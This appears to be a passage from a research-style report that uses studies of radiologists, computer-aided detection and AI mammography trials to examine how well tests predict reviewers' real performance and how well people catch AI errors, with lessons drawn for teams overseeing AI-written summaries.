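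The way Soh and colleagues chose the cases probably matters too. For each reader, they aimed to include ten cancers that the reader had originally caught and ten that the reader had missed. A reader with such a set had a clinical hit rate of 50% by design. If this reader normally catches 80% of cancers and all cancers are equally hard to see, the reader should catch about 16 of the 20 on a second reading. The hit rate would then rise from 50% to 80% with no change in ability or effort. Real cancers vary in difficulty, which would make the rise smaller. When five other experts read one of these sets twice, their median hit rate was 70% both times.

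An AI oversight team could make the same mistake. If it built a test from errors its reviewers had missed at work, the reviewers would almost certainly do better on the test than they had the first time. The team might then conclude that people are more careful when tested, or that recent training had worked.

Soh and colleagues also measured how closely each reader's test decisions matched the original ones, using Kendall's coefficient of concordance (W). The group values were between 0.69 and 0.73. When the five other experts read the same cases twice under identical conditions, W was 0.77. These values look high partly because of the scale. With two readings,

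W = (1 + ρ) / 2

where ρ is the rank correlation between them, so unrelated decisions would give a W of 0.5. The values of 0.69 to 0.73 correspond to correlations of about 0.38 to 0.46, compared with 0.54 for identical conditions. Test decisions therefore matched clinical decisions nearly as well as an expert's decisions match when the expert repeats a test. But this is agreement about individual cases, so it does not show whether the best reader in the test was also the best in the clinic.

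A larger American study shows how much test scores depend on the difficulty of the cases. Miglioretti, Ichikawa and colleagues (2017), in *Correlation Between Screening Mammography Interpretive Performance on a Test Set and Performance*, tested 83 radiologists from six regional registries. In the tests, the radiologists flagged an average of 69% of the women whom a panel of experts would have recalled. At work, they flagged 87% of the women who had cancer. The test cases were harder, so this gap is not good evidence of a large laboratory effect. Among the women in the test sets who had cancer, radiologists taking the tests flagged 72–83%, depending on the set, and the radiologists who had originally read the same mammograms in the clinic had flagged 73–83%. Most of those original readers did not take part in the study.

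Other comparisons gave mixed results. Evans and colleagues' radiologists caught a higher percentage of cancers in the laboratory than in the clinic, by 18 points, probably in part because cancers were much more common in the laboratory. Lewis and colleagues found that radiologists employed by Australia's screening programme averaged a hit rate of 85% at conference workshops and 78% at their workplaces. However, radiologists who attend conferences may differ from those who don't, and the 13 screening radiologists who took tests in both places showed no significant difference between the two.

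An employer therefore can't convert a test score into a hit rate at work by adding or subtracting a fixed number of points. None of these studies isolates the laboratory effect. Researchers would need to give people the same cases, with the same information and the same share of cancers, and vary only whether they believed a patient's care depended on the answer.

### PERFORMS and three years of screening

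Even if a test misjudges how accurate readers are, it may still rank them correctly. The largest studies of this come from England, where readers in the national screening programme take the PERFORMS (Personal Performance in Mammographic Screening) test. Each set typically contains 60 difficult cases, about a third of them cancers. Readers see the correct answers at the end of each set, and the scheme offers support and training to anyone who scores far below their colleagues. All readers in the programme must take part, according to Michalopoulou, Darker and colleagues (2025), in *Breast imaging readers' performance in the PERFORMS test-set based assessment scheme*.

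In an early study, *Can real-life screening performance be predicted by an individual's PERFORMS data?*, Chen, James and colleagues (2019) sorted 447 readers into four groups by whether they detected many or few cancers at work and whether they recalled many or few women. Readers who detected many cancers had higher test scores than those who detected few and recalled many. The difference was statistically significant, but the published statistics imply that the grouping accounted for less than 4% of the variation in test scores.

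The same team's fuller analysis, published in 2020, covered 452 readers between 2013 and 2016. Each had completed at least five test sets and had been the first reader for at least 4,500 women. Readers with higher test scores tended to detect more cancers per 1,000 women at work (a correlation of 0.179). Those who recalled more women in the tests also tended to recall more at work (0.146). The correlation between tests and work was highest for positive predictive value, the share of recalled women who have cancer (0.263).

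An AI oversight team can also measure its positive predictive value without finding the errors it missed. The insurance reviewers flagged 114 summaries in a week and 16 were faulty, so their positive predictive value was 14%. The English readers averaged 16%. The published paper prints this as 0.16%, a proportion with a percent sign added by mistake.

The team described all three correlations as strong, but a correlation of 0.263 means one measure accounts for only 7% of the variation in the other. Miglioretti and colleagues classed correlations below 0.2 as very weak and those between 0.2 and 0.4 as weak. With 452 readers, even a very weak correlation can be statistically significant.

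Chen, James and colleagues (2021) found a similar result for missed cancers in *The relationship between missed breast cancers on mammography*. They measured misses at work by counting cancers that a first reader had missed and a second reader had found. Among 536 readers, the number missed in the tests had a correlation of 0.228 with the rate missed at work. The paper concludes that the test accurately reflects real-life performance, but a correlation of that size is too weak to support this. The clinical count also omits cancers that both readers missed.

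Smaller studies have mostly reported higher correlations. Scott and colleagues (2009), cited by Miglioretti and colleagues, found correlations of 0.29 to 0.41 on several measures among 39 British readers. Among 41 radiologists in New South Wales, hit rates on an Australian test correlated with three measures of cancer detection at work, at 0.44 to 0.55. But with about 40 people, a correlation must exceed roughly 0.31 to be statistically significant, so small studies that emphasise their significant results tend to overstate correlations.

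| Readers | Measure at work | Correlation with the equivalent or related test measure |
|---|---|---|
| 452 in England | Cancers detected per 1,000 women | 0.18 |
| 452 in England | Recall rate | 0.15 |
| 452 in England | Positive predictive value | 0.26 |
| 536 in England | Cancers missed by the first reader and found by the second | 0.23 |
| 39 in the UK | Several measures | 0.29 to 0.41 |
| 41 in New South Wales | Three measures of cancer detection | 0.44 to 0.55 |
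| 83 in the US, all test sets | Hit rate | 0.15 |
| 83 in the US, all test sets | Share of healthy women not recalled | 0.14 |

### How much of the weakness is due to chance?

A low correlation can mean that the test measures the wrong thing, or that the clinical results are too noisy to show which readers are good. Noise is a serious problem because cancer is rare. The English readers detected an average of 7.79 cancers per 1,000 women, so a reader who had examined 4,500 women would have found about 35. Chance alone would typically move that number by about six in either direction.

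The size of this effect follows from the usual formula for the standard deviation of a proportion:

√(0.00779 × 0.99221 / 4,500) = 0.00131, or 1.31 cancers per 1,000 women

The readers' observed detection rates had a standard deviation of 1.55 per 1,000, only slightly more than chance would produce by itself. *Reliability* is the share of the observed variance that is not due to chance:

reliability = 1 − (1.31² / 1.55²) ≈ 0.285

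Dividing the observed correlation by the square root of the reliability gives an estimate of what the correlation would be if each reader's clinical detection rate were known exactly:

0.179 / √0.285 ≈ 0.34

The corrected correlation depends on how many women each reader examined, and the study required at least 4,500. If everyone had been the first reader for 9,000 women, chance would produce a standard deviation of only 0.93 per 1,000. The reliability would then be 0.64 and the corrected correlation 0.22. Actual workloads vary widely. *Optimum screening mammography reading volumes* (2021) included English readers who examined from 1,000 to 45,000 mammograms between 2014 and 2017. The corrected correlation for the 452 readers is probably between 0.22 and 0.34, or slightly below that range.

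The same calculation for the other two measures gives a different picture.

| Measure at work | Observed correlation | Corrected, at 4,500 women each | Corrected, at 9,000 women each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers detected per 1,000 women | 0.18 | 0.34 | 0.22 |
| Positive predictive value | 0.26 | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| Recall rate | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

A reader who examines 4,500 women recalls about 240 of them, which is enough that noise hardly affects the recall rate, so the weak correlation for recall must have another cause. The 2020 analysis suggests the laboratory effect, since readers know that recalling a woman in a test has no consequences for her. Recall rates in the two settings may also measure different things. A high recall rate can be a sign of skill in a test where a third of the cases are cancers, but it mostly reflects false alarms at work, where more than 99% of women are healthy.

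These corrections assume that every reader has the same number of cases and the same mix of women, and that chance errors in the clinical results are unrelated to the test scores. But some clinics see older women, who have more cancers, so detection rates vary for reasons unrelated to skill, and the corrections do not remove this variation. They also do not adjust for noise in the test itself, which is appropriate for judging how useful the existing test is but underestimates how well a longer test might predict performance. Of the 706 readers invited, 124 declined to share their data. If weaker readers were more likely to decline, the remaining readers would be more alike than readers in general, which would lower the correlation.

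A short test can be less noisy than years of records. Michalopoulou and colleagues gave 110 readers from six countries a set of 38 difficult cases. The set included 18 breasts with cancer, and readers caught 73.6% of these on average. By the same method, chance alone would give readers' scores a standard deviation of about 10 points. The observed standard deviation was 19.7, so the scores' reliability was about 0.72. By this estimate, a single test separates readers more consistently than three years of cancer detection rates do, but the skill it measures may be only partly relevant to their work.

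If 2% of summaries are faulty, each insurance reviewer on an AI oversight team would encounter about 780 errors in six months, whereas an English reader finds about 35 cancers among 4,500 women. With 780 errors, chance would move a hit rate of 80% by only about 1.4 points. The team could then measure each reviewer's accuracy very precisely, but only if it knew which summaries were faulty.

### Ability or willingness to flag?

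Reviewers could keep the same ranking in both settings because some are better at recognising errors, or just because some flag more freely. Miglioretti and colleagues discuss a study by Rutter and Taplin (2000) that tried to distinguish these explanations. In the study, 27 radiologists in one American health plan read 113 test cases, 30 of them with cancer. Their clinical records covered an average of 1,890 mammograms each but only 15 cancers, so Rutter and Taplin used a statistical model that gave less weight to extreme results based on few cases.

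Radiologists who recalled fewer healthy women in the test also tended to do so at work, with a correlation of 0.41. The correlation for hit rates was only about 0.19, and the data were consistent with anything from −0.27 to 0.59. (Miglioretti and colleagues print it as −0.18, but the middle of that range is positive.)

The model then estimated each radiologist's ability to tell cancers from healthy cases separately from their general readiness to flag, much as d′ and c do. The correlation between test and practice was 0.22 for readiness to flag and −0.03 for ability. These estimates suggest that the test predicted readiness to some extent but not ability, although the plausible range for ability, −0.48 to 0.45, includes all the corrected English correlations.

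The English results also suggest the reverse, since recall rates had the weakest correlation there. One explanation is that the American radiologists worked together and may have had similar skill, which would leave few differences for a test to detect. The clinical results also included decisions made after ultrasound or magnified images, which may require different skills from reading ordinary mammograms.

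### Harder tests with fewer cancers

Miglioretti and colleagues were the first to examine whether a test's make-up affects how well it ranks people. They randomly assigned the 83 radiologists to one of four sets of 109 mammograms, and 48 of them took a fifth set about two years later. Three of the sets contained 15 cancers each, and the other two contained 30 each. The experts classed a third of the cancers in the harder sets as subtle, compared with 13% in the easier sets.

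Across all five sets, the correlation between hit rates in the tests and at work was only 0.15, but it varied widely with the type of test. The table shows the results when the researchers marked the tests against confirmed cancers and when they used the experts' view of who should be recalled.

| Type of test set | Test results compared | Correlation, marked against confirmed cancers | Correlation, marked against experts' recalls |
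|---|---|---|---|
| 15 cancers, harder to detect | 36 | 0.37 | 0.46 |
| 15 cancers, all sets | 52 | 0.21 | 0.33 |
| 30 cancers, all sets | 26 | −0.13 | −0.28 |

The negative correlations are small enough to be chance variation around zero. The highest correlation, 0.46, is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.16 to 0.69. It would probably be lower in a repeat of the study, because it is the largest of many that the researchers calculated.

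Chance is a less likely explanation for the overall difference between tests with few cancers and tests with many. If the results were independent, a gap as wide as the one between 0.33 and −0.28 would arise by chance about 1% of the time. But for the tests marked against confirmed cancers, the figure is about 17%. The case for using fewer cancers therefore depends partly on how the tests are marked.

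Easy cancers do little to distinguish between radiologists, since nearly everyone finds them. Miglioretti and colleagues are less sure why having fewer cancers would help. A smaller number should make the hit rate noisier and so reduce the correlation. Perhaps radiologists behave more as they do at work when cancers are less common, because people change how readily they flag cases as prevalence changes. Difficulty alone did not seem to be enough, since the one set that combined harder cases with 30 cancers had a correlation of −0.51, though this came from only 15 radiologists.

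Marking against expert opinion may help by adding cases that a good reader should flag. In the sets with 15 cancers, the experts thought another 14 to 21 women also needed further tests, even though they turned out to be healthy. Including these women roughly doubles the number of cases to flag. An AI oversight team could similarly ask experts which summaries a careful reviewer should question, including some that prove correct.

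Half of the 100 summaries in the insurance team's two-hour test were faulty, a larger share than in any of the American sets. If the share were 14%, as in the sets that ranked radiologists best, the test would include only 14 errors. To keep 50 errors at that share, the team would need about 357 summaries, and each reviewer would spend about seven hours on the test. The English results suggest that such a low share may not be essential, since PERFORMS has a high share of cancers and still ranks readers better than chance.

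### What an employer could do with the scores

The strongest argument for test sets is that they can identify weak readers sooner than clinical records can. The 2020 PERFORMS analysis classed a reader as an outlier if their cancer detection or overall accuracy on any test set was more than 1.5 times the interquartile range (the spread of the middle half of scores) below the 25th percentile. At work, the 56 outliers detected an average of 7.2 cancers per 1,000 women, and the other 396 readers detected 7.9 (p = 0.002). The outliers' recall rate was similar to that of the other readers (5.5% and 5.3%), so they did not detect fewer cancers simply because they recalled fewer women. Their positive predictive value was also lower, at 14% compared with 17%.

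A shortfall of that size in one reader would take years to show up in clinical records. A reader whose true rate was 7.2 would have to examine nearly 60,000 women, or about 12 years' work at 5,000 women a year, before the gap from 7.9 was twice the likely chance error. Soh, Lee and colleagues (2012), in *Assessing reader performance in radiology, an imperfect science*, add that some clinical measures do not accurately measure what they are meant to. For example, recall rates are often used in place of false-alarm rates.

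The test would still flag many people wrongly. If true detection rates follow a normal curve within each group, the corrected English figures imply that 43% to 53% of outliers are among the weakest quarter of readers, compared with 25% of readers chosen at random. Michalopoulou and colleagues say that a very low score should prompt further investigation but does not necessarily indicate poor practice. Three of their 110 readers were outliers for cancer detection, and at least one reader caught no cancers, possibly because of difficult circumstances during the test.

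Choosing between two ordinary candidates is harder. With a corrected correlation of 0.34, the candidate with the higher test score would perform better at work about 61% of the time. With a correlation of 0.22, the figure would be about 57%. These odds could help an employer who hires many people, since small improvements add up across a large group. But they give little reason to prefer one applicant to another unless their scores are very far apart.

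Test scores are even less useful for forecasting one person's accuracy. Assuming 4,500 women per reader, about 95% of readers have true detection rates within 1.6 per 1,000 of the average. Knowing a reader's test score narrows that margin to about 1.5. If the lower correlation of 0.22 is correct, the score narrows the margin by less than 3%. A manager would learn almost nothing from a test of this quality about whether a particular reviewer would catch 80% of errors.

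These studies also provide little evidence about how long a score remains informative. The English researchers compared test scores with clinical results from about the same three years. Rutter and Taplin compared scores with earlier results, as did Miglioretti and colleagues for their first four test sets. A correlation with past work shows that a test measures something relevant, but people can improve or decline after they take it. *Test-set results can predict participants' development in breast-screen cancer detection* is an exception, because it linked 41 readers' scores to changes in their detection rates around the time of their first test.

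## Did laboratory findings on computer aids hold up in radiology clinics?

Even if a test can't reliably rank individual radiologists, it may still show which way of working is better, because averaging over many people removes much of the noise in individual scores. Radiology is a good field in which to check this, because researchers tested computer aids in short studies before clinics used them on millions of patients.

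### The case for computer-aided detection

Computer-aided detection (CAD) software marks suspicious areas on a mammogram, and the radiologist decides whether each mark needs further tests. The US Food and Drug Administration approved CAD for mammography in 1998, after promising results on sets of selected mammograms. Medicare, the public insurance scheme for older Americans, raised its payments for CAD in 2002. By 2008, radiologists were using it for 74% of Medicare screening mammograms, according to *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (Lehman, Wellman and colleagues, 2015).

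Some of the most impressive figures for computer-aided detection (CAD) were estimates made without observing anyone use the software. In *Improvement in sensitivity of screening mammography with computer-aided detection*, Brem, Baum and colleagues (2003) reviewed mammograms that radiologists had judged normal or benign 9 to 24 months before a cancer diagnosis. They estimated that 123 of the cancers should have prompted further tests, and that the software would have marked 80 of these. They then calculated that CAD would raise radiologists' hit rate from 75.4% to 91.4%, assuming that radiologists acted on every correct mark. If they acted on half, the same method would give 83.4%.

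Other researchers observed radiologists at work. In a 2001 study by Freer and Ulissey, radiologists read the mammograms of 12,860 women unaided, then immediately rechecked the areas the software had marked. They found 41 cancers unaided and eight more after checking the marks, an increase of 19.5%, while the share of women they recalled rose from 6.5% to 7.7%. *Screening mammograms* (2006) reports a smaller gain from a similar study, in which radiologists found eight cancers with the software's help in addition to the 105 they had found unaided.

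The order of the two readings favoured the software. A cancer that the radiologist found unaided counted for both methods, so the marks could raise the number of cancers found but could hardly lower it. Radiologists who know they will see the marks may also search less carefully beforehand, which would make the unaided reading worse than it would be without CAD.

*Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)* describes a 2003 laboratory study that compared complete readings with and without CAD. Nineteen radiologists read 120 cases, including 31 that had led to *interval cancers*, which are found between screening rounds. With CAD, they identified 42.1% of the cancers, up from 32.2%, but they also recalled 23.9% of the cases without cancer, up from 16.9%. Seventeen of the radiologists caught more cancers with CAD, and all 19 recalled more women who did not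 have cancer.

The usual formulas give a d′ of 0.50 for these totals without CAD and 0.51 with it, while the criterion falls from 0.71 to 0.45. The radiologists caught more cancers because they became more willing to flag cases in general, which they could have done without the software.

### Results in American clinics

In 2007, Joshua Fenton and colleagues published a large clinical comparison covering 429,345 mammograms from 43 American facilities between 1998 and 2002. They followed the women for a year to find cancers that radiologists had missed. Seven of the facilities adopted CAD during the study and used it for an average of 18 months. After adoption, their radiologists' hit rate rose from 80.4% to 84.0%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The false-alarm rate rose from 9.8% to 12.8%, which is too large a rise to attribute to chance, and the biopsy rate rose by about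 20%.

Lehman and colleagues studied more recent digital mammograms and had far more data from CAD users. Between 2003 and 2009, 271 radiologists read 495,818 mammograms with CAD and 129,807 without it. They detected 4.1 cancers per 1,000 mammograms with or without CAD. With CAD, they found slightly more ductal carcinoma in situ, an early non-invasive form (1.2 per 1,000 versus 0.9), but no more invasive cancers.

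Of these radiologists, 107 worked both with and without CAD, so Lehman and colleagues could compare each person with themselves. The radiologists caught 83.3% of cancers with CAD and 89.6% without it. Lehman and colleagues advise caution because this result comes from a subgroup and radiologists may have used CAD for more difficult cases. The estimate is also imprecise. The odds of catching a cancer with CAD were 0.53 times the odds without it, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.29 to 0.97.

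The d′ and c values in the table come from applying the formulas to the published rates. Each cell gives the figure without CAD, then with it.

| | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory, 19 radiologists | 32.2% → 42.1% | 16.9% → 23.9% | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.71 → 0.45 |
| Seven facilities, before and after adoption | 80.4% → 84.0% | 9.8% → 12.8% | 2.15 → 2.13 | 0.22 → 0.07 |
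| 271 radiologists, 2003–2009 | 87.3% → 85.3% | 8.6% → 8.4% | 2.51 → 2.43 | 0.11 → 0.16 |
| The 107 who worked both ways | 89.6% → 83.3% | 10.4% → 9.3% | 2.52 → 2.29 | 0.00 → 0.18 |

The laboratory study's hit rates suggested an improvement that did not appear in the clinics. Its d′ results, however, were similar to those from the seven facilities. In both places, CAD changed how readily people flagged cases but did not help them tell cancers from healthy tissue. A short test's headline figure can therefore be misleading even when its other results predict clinical performance. The later clinical data fit the laboratory findings less well, because radiologists using CAD in those years did not flag cases more readily.

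Some studies in clinics had more encouraging results. *Single reading with computer-aided detection for screening mammography* (2008) reports a British trial, with 31,057 women, of whether CAD could replace the second of two readers. One reader with CAD found 198 of 227 cancers and two readers found 199, though the single reader recalled slightly more women (3.9% compared with 3.4%). AuntMinnie's *Study finds that CAD improves mammography's sensitivity* describes an American study by Gromet in which a single reader found a larger share of cancers with CAD, with only a small rise in recalls.

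The British result seems to conflict with Lehman and colleagues', because CAD found about as many extra cancers as a second reader usually finds. But the trial had no group in which one person read alone without CAD, so it did not measure what the software added. Its result could help a hospital choose between CAD and a second reader, but a hospital that has only ever had one reader needs the American comparison.

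### Why the marks helped so little

In the 2003 laboratory study, about 18 of the software's 340 marks pointed to a cancer, or one in 19. Fenton and colleagues estimated that radiologists in ordinary screening see nearly 2,000 false marks for each one that points to a cancer. Anyone who works with such marks for a few weeks will learn to dismiss them, and will probably dismiss some correct ones too. Lehman and colleagues calculated that even if CAD raised the hit rate by a fifth, it would find one extra cancer per 1,000 women, and the radiologist would have to reject 2,000 to 4,000 false marks to find it.

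CAD can also mislead radiologists by leaving a lesion unmarked. Lehman and colleagues cite a large laboratory study by Taplin and colleagues (2006), in which radiologists were less likely to flag visible lesions without calcium deposits if CAD had left them unmarked. A calculation like the one by Brem and colleagues leaves out these lost detections because it counts only cancers that radiologists had already overlooked.

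A computer aid can also help some readers and hinder others, which an average doesn't show. *How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions* (Povyakalo, Alberdi and Strigini, 2013) reanalysed a study in which 50 professionals read 180 mammograms with and without CAD. Among the 44 who were less good at telling cancers from healthy cases, CAD raised the hit rate on easier cancers by 1.6 percentage points. Among the six best, it lowered the hit rate on difficult cancers by 14.5 points. Those six were picked out after the fact, so the size of the loss is uncertain. Still, a team that gives its best reviewers an AI assistant should check whether it helps them.

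Inexperience with the software does not seem to explain the poor results. Lehman and colleagues left out each radiologist's first year with CAD and found no difference on any measure. Fenton and colleagues left out the first three months and found much the same result. They also detected no change in CAD's effect over time, although they had only 156 cancers from after adoption. The gap between laboratory and clinic therefore seems to come mainly from conditions present from the start, such as the rarity of cancer. A six-month laboratory study with the same unusual mix of cases could have been just as misleading.

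### Deferring to AI or discounting it

Modern AI systems learn from large collections of images and make far fewer false marks than older computer aids, but laboratory studies of radiologists using them have still given reasons for doubt. *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, a joint statement by five radiology societies, notes that recent research has called into question whether people and AI systems catch each other's errors.

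In the best-known of these experiments, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists sort 50 mammograms into standard categories of suspicion for cancer, with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The suggestions were right for the first ten mammograms, which gave the radiologists reason to trust them, and wrong for 12 of the next 40. The least experienced radiologists chose the correct category 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and 46%. Psychologists call this tendency to follow a computer's advice too readily *automation bias*.

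In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers each read the same 20 brain scans with and without AI. The AI wrongly reported an aneurysm in half of the scans. Inexperienced readers rated these scans as unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without AI, but in only 7 of 30 with it. Moderately experienced readers went from 18 to 14, and very experienced readers stayed at 19. Each group probably had only three readers, so the study is weak evidence that experience fully protects readers from false AI reports, particularly as Dratsch and colleagues found that it did not.

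Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues found what looks like the opposite problem, in that the AI's predictions did not improve radiologists' assessments on average, although the AI alone was more accurate than most of the radiologists. *OmniMechanism Design for Human-AI Collaboration with Impressionable Minds* (2026) describes their data, which cover 227 radiologists and 324 chest X-rays. The result comes from a part of the experiment in which 159 radiologists each estimated the probability of various abnormalities in 60 cases. They read 15 cases in each of four conditions, with or without the AI's prediction and with or without the patient's clinical history. The history did improve their assessments.

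Agarwal and colleagues traced this to two mistakes. Radiologists gave the AI's prediction too little weight compared with their own impression. They also treated the two as independent opinions, although both came from the same X-ray and so tended to share errors. The researchers concluded that, unless radiologists can correct these mistakes, it is usually better to give a case to either a radiologist or the AI than to both.

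People can give AI too little weight and still be misled by it. Suppose a radiologist working alone would estimate a 20% chance of disease, the AI estimates 80%, and the radiologist settles on 40%. If the AI is usually more accurate than the radiologist, 40% is too small a shift. But if the AI is wrong about this patient, the radiologist has still moved in the wrong direction, perhaps far enough to order an unnecessary test.

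Neither experiment resembles months of use. In Dratsch and colleagues' experiment, 30% of the suggestions in the main set were wrong, and nobody's health depended on the answers. At work, rarer errors could make people defer to the AI more, while higher stakes could make them defer to it less.

### AI in Swedish and German screening

The largest randomised trial went well, although these experiments might lead a hospital to expect little from AI. The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial randomly assigned 105,934 Swedish women to standard reading by two radiologists or to reading with AI support. Lund University explains that the AI determined how many radiologists would read each mammogram and marked suspicious areas. It scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* reports that one radiologist read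 mammograms scored 1 to 9 and two read those scored 10.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, reports that among the first 80,033 women in the trial, radiologists detected 6.1 cancers per 1,000 with AI and 5.1 without it, a difference just short of statistical significance (p = 0.052). *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* reports that for the whole trial, the rates were 6.4 and 5.0, and radiologists had 44% less reading to do with AI.

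*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026), the latest analysis, adds interval cancers, which are those diagnosed before the next screening round or within two years of the last one. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it. These rates correspond to about 82 and 93 women, so the 12% reduction is uncertain, and the data are compatible with anything from about 35% fewer to 18% more. The trial met its aim of showing that AI did not make this rate unacceptably worse.

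The hit rate was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without it (p = 0.031), while specificity was 98.5% in both groups. The hit rate with AI follows from the other figures:

6.4 / (6.4 + 1.55) ≈ 80.5%

Most of this improvement comes from finding more cancers at screening rather than missing fewer. Screening with AI found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but interval cancers fell by only 0.2 per 1,000. Most of the extra cancers would therefore not otherwise have been diagnosed within two years. The European Cancer Prevention Organization's panel regards finding them as a real benefit, since most were small invasive cancers that had not spread to the lymph nodes. Later screening rounds should show how many of these cancers radiologists simply found earlier.

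A laboratory estimate came fairly close to the trial's result in this case. In *Can artificial intelligence reduce the interval cancer rate in mammography screening?*, Lång, Hofvind and colleagues (2021) ran an AI system on the earlier mammograms of 429 Swedish women with interval cancers. In 19% of cases, the AI gave the highest risk score and located the cancer correctly, and radiologists could see at least slight signs of it in hindsight. As with the early work on CAD, this figure is an upper limit that assumes radiologists act on every correct warning. The trial's 12% is lower, but its range of uncertainty easily includes 19%.

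*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (*Nature Medicine*, 2025) reports on PRAIM, a German study that followed 463,094 women and 119 radiologists at 12 sites between July 2021 and February 2023. The AI labelled some mammograms as normal. If a radiologist read a mammogram as normal but the AI had classified it as highly suspicious, an alert called the *safety net* prompted the radiologist to reconsider. Radiologists chose whether to use the AI software for each mammogram, so the AI and non-AI groups could differ in ways that the statistical adjustments did not remove.

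| | MASAI, without AI | MASAI, with AI | PRAIM, without AI | PRAIM, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers detected per 1,000 women | 5.0 | 6.4 | 5.7 | 6.7 |
| Women recalled | 2.0% (first 80,033 women) | 2.2% (first 80,033 women) | 3.8% | 3.7% |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.76 | 1.55 | not reported | not reported |
| Follow-up for interval cancers | 2 years | 2 years | none | none |

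AI support therefore did better in the method comparison in Sweden, and probably in Germany, whereas CAD had not in the United States. Better software is one likely reason. The programmes also used the software differently, with scores that directed radiologists' time to the riskiest mammograms or alerts that appeared only after a radiologist had judged a suspicious one normal. Since MASAI tested the whole package at once, it can't show how much each part contributed. But it compared the package with the procedure it would replace, which helps a hospital decide whether to switch.

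### What the screening figures leave out

All these outcomes measure the combined performance of the radiologists and the AI. An organisation that relies on people to catch an AI system's errors needs to know what share of those errors the people catch. The combined figure can hide this share, as two hypothetical programmes show. In both, the AI misses 10 of 100 cancers.

| | First programme | Second programme |
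|---|---|---|
| Cancers the AI flagged, and radiologists accepted | 85 of 90 | 90 of 90 |
| Cancers the AI missed, and radiologists caught | 5 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Total caught | 90 | 90 |

Both programmes have a hit rate of 90%, but radiologists in the second catch none of the AI's misses. If the AI became less accurate after an update, the second programme would have no protection against any additional misses.

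In PRAIM, radiologists and the specialists who reviewed their doubtful cases diagnosed 20 cancers among mammograms that the AI had labelled normal. Whether that is a large share of the cancers the AI missed won't be clear until the interval cancers are known. The AI's safety net also alerted radiologists 3,959 times when its reading differed from theirs. They accepted 1,077 of these alerts (27%), which led to 204 cancer diagnoses. Some of the 2,882 alerts they rejected may have been correct.

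MASAI's researchers could make a better estimate by sorting both the detected cancers and the interval cancers by AI score. Norwegian data in *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* allow a rough one. An earlier version of the AI, which MASAI used, gave scores below 10 to 12.9% of screen-detected cancers and 55% of interval cancers. If the same shares applied in MASAI, single readers would have caught about 0.83 low-scoring cancers per 1,000 women and missed about 0.85, a hit rate of about 49%, compared with 80.5% overall.

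That estimate combines data from two countries, and it probably makes the readers look less accurate than they were, because many interval cancers are invisible or do not yet exist at the time of screening. But the prevalence effect should be strongest among low-scoring mammograms, where cancers would be rarer than in ordinary screening and the radiologist would already have seen the AI's low score. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* also warns that radiologists may unconsciously change how readily they flag mammograms when the mammograms are sorted by risk.

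In ScreenTrustCAD, another Swedish study, two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result, and the AI acted as a third reader, according to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*. This design makes it easier to count how many of the AI's misses the radiologists find, because they cannot defer to a result they haven't seen. But that count measures how well people would do without the AI's influence, whereas reviewers at work can usually see the AI output they are checking.

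None of these trials and deployments reports what share of the AI's errors radiologists caught, or whether that share changed from month to month. *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias* (2026) describes direct evidence on such biases in breast imaging as limited.

### Five years of AI for lung clots

The closest thing to a long record of radiologists checking AI is a study of another part of the body, the lungs. In *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026) studied an American hospital system that introduced AI at eight sites between August 2019 and July 2022 to detect pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. They analysed 117,063 scans and 389 radiologists from before and after the AI was introduced, and followed its use for up to five years.

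At first, radiologists rejected about 30% of the AI's reports of a clot. By the second year they rejected 12–13%, and the rate then roughly levelled off. When the AI reported no clot, radiologists disagreed in 2–3% of cases throughout. A test in the first weeks would have predicted later disagreement with the AI's negative reports well, but greatly overestimated how often radiologists would later reject its positive ones. The initial reluctance is consistent with the experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, in which radiologists gave too little weight to an unfamiliar AI.

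The drop could mean that radiologists had learned when to trust the AI or that they had stopped questioning it, and Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues say their data fit both explanations. Suppose ten of every 100 positive reports are wrong, and radiologists at first reject 30 reports, including all ten wrong ones. If they later reject 12, these could be the ten wrong reports and two correct ones, which would be a great improvement. But the same rejection rate could also come from rejecting two wrong reports and ten correct ones, in which case radiologists would be catching 20% of false alarms, down from 100%.

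Follow-up scans provide little evidence on whether radiologists were right to reject the AI's positive reports. Only 3.8% of patients had another scan within 30 days, and the published percentages imply that only 26 of them had a positive AI report that the radiologist had rejected. On the second scan, the radiologist and the AI agreed that there was no clot in 17 cases and a clot in eight. The radiologist may still have been right the first time in those eight cases, since a clot can form between scans.

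The hospital's radiologists also changed over the five years. Each appeared in the data for an average of 1.7 years, so the second-year rate partly reflects different people from the first-year rate. The vendor improved the interface during the same period, and sites that adopted the AI late have no data for the final years. A study that followed a fixed group of radiologists would show whether they became more accepting.

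Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues emphasise how much radiologists differed, with some rejecting half of the AI's positive reports in a year and others almost none. Some of this variation is probably chance, because the median radiologist read 5.4 of these scans a month, which would produce only about seven positive reports a year. If every radiologist had the same 16% chance of rejecting a positive report, about 30% of those with seven would reject none, and about 9% would reject three or more.

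The software's activity log also did not show who was checking well. Radiologists who hovered over 26% of the AI's alerts to see the evidence agreed with its positive reports 91% of the time, while those who hovered over 8% or 45% agreed 81% of the time. The researchers suggest that the 8% group was ignoring the AI and the 45% group was examining it closely, but a manager who saw only the agreement rate could not tell the two groups apart.

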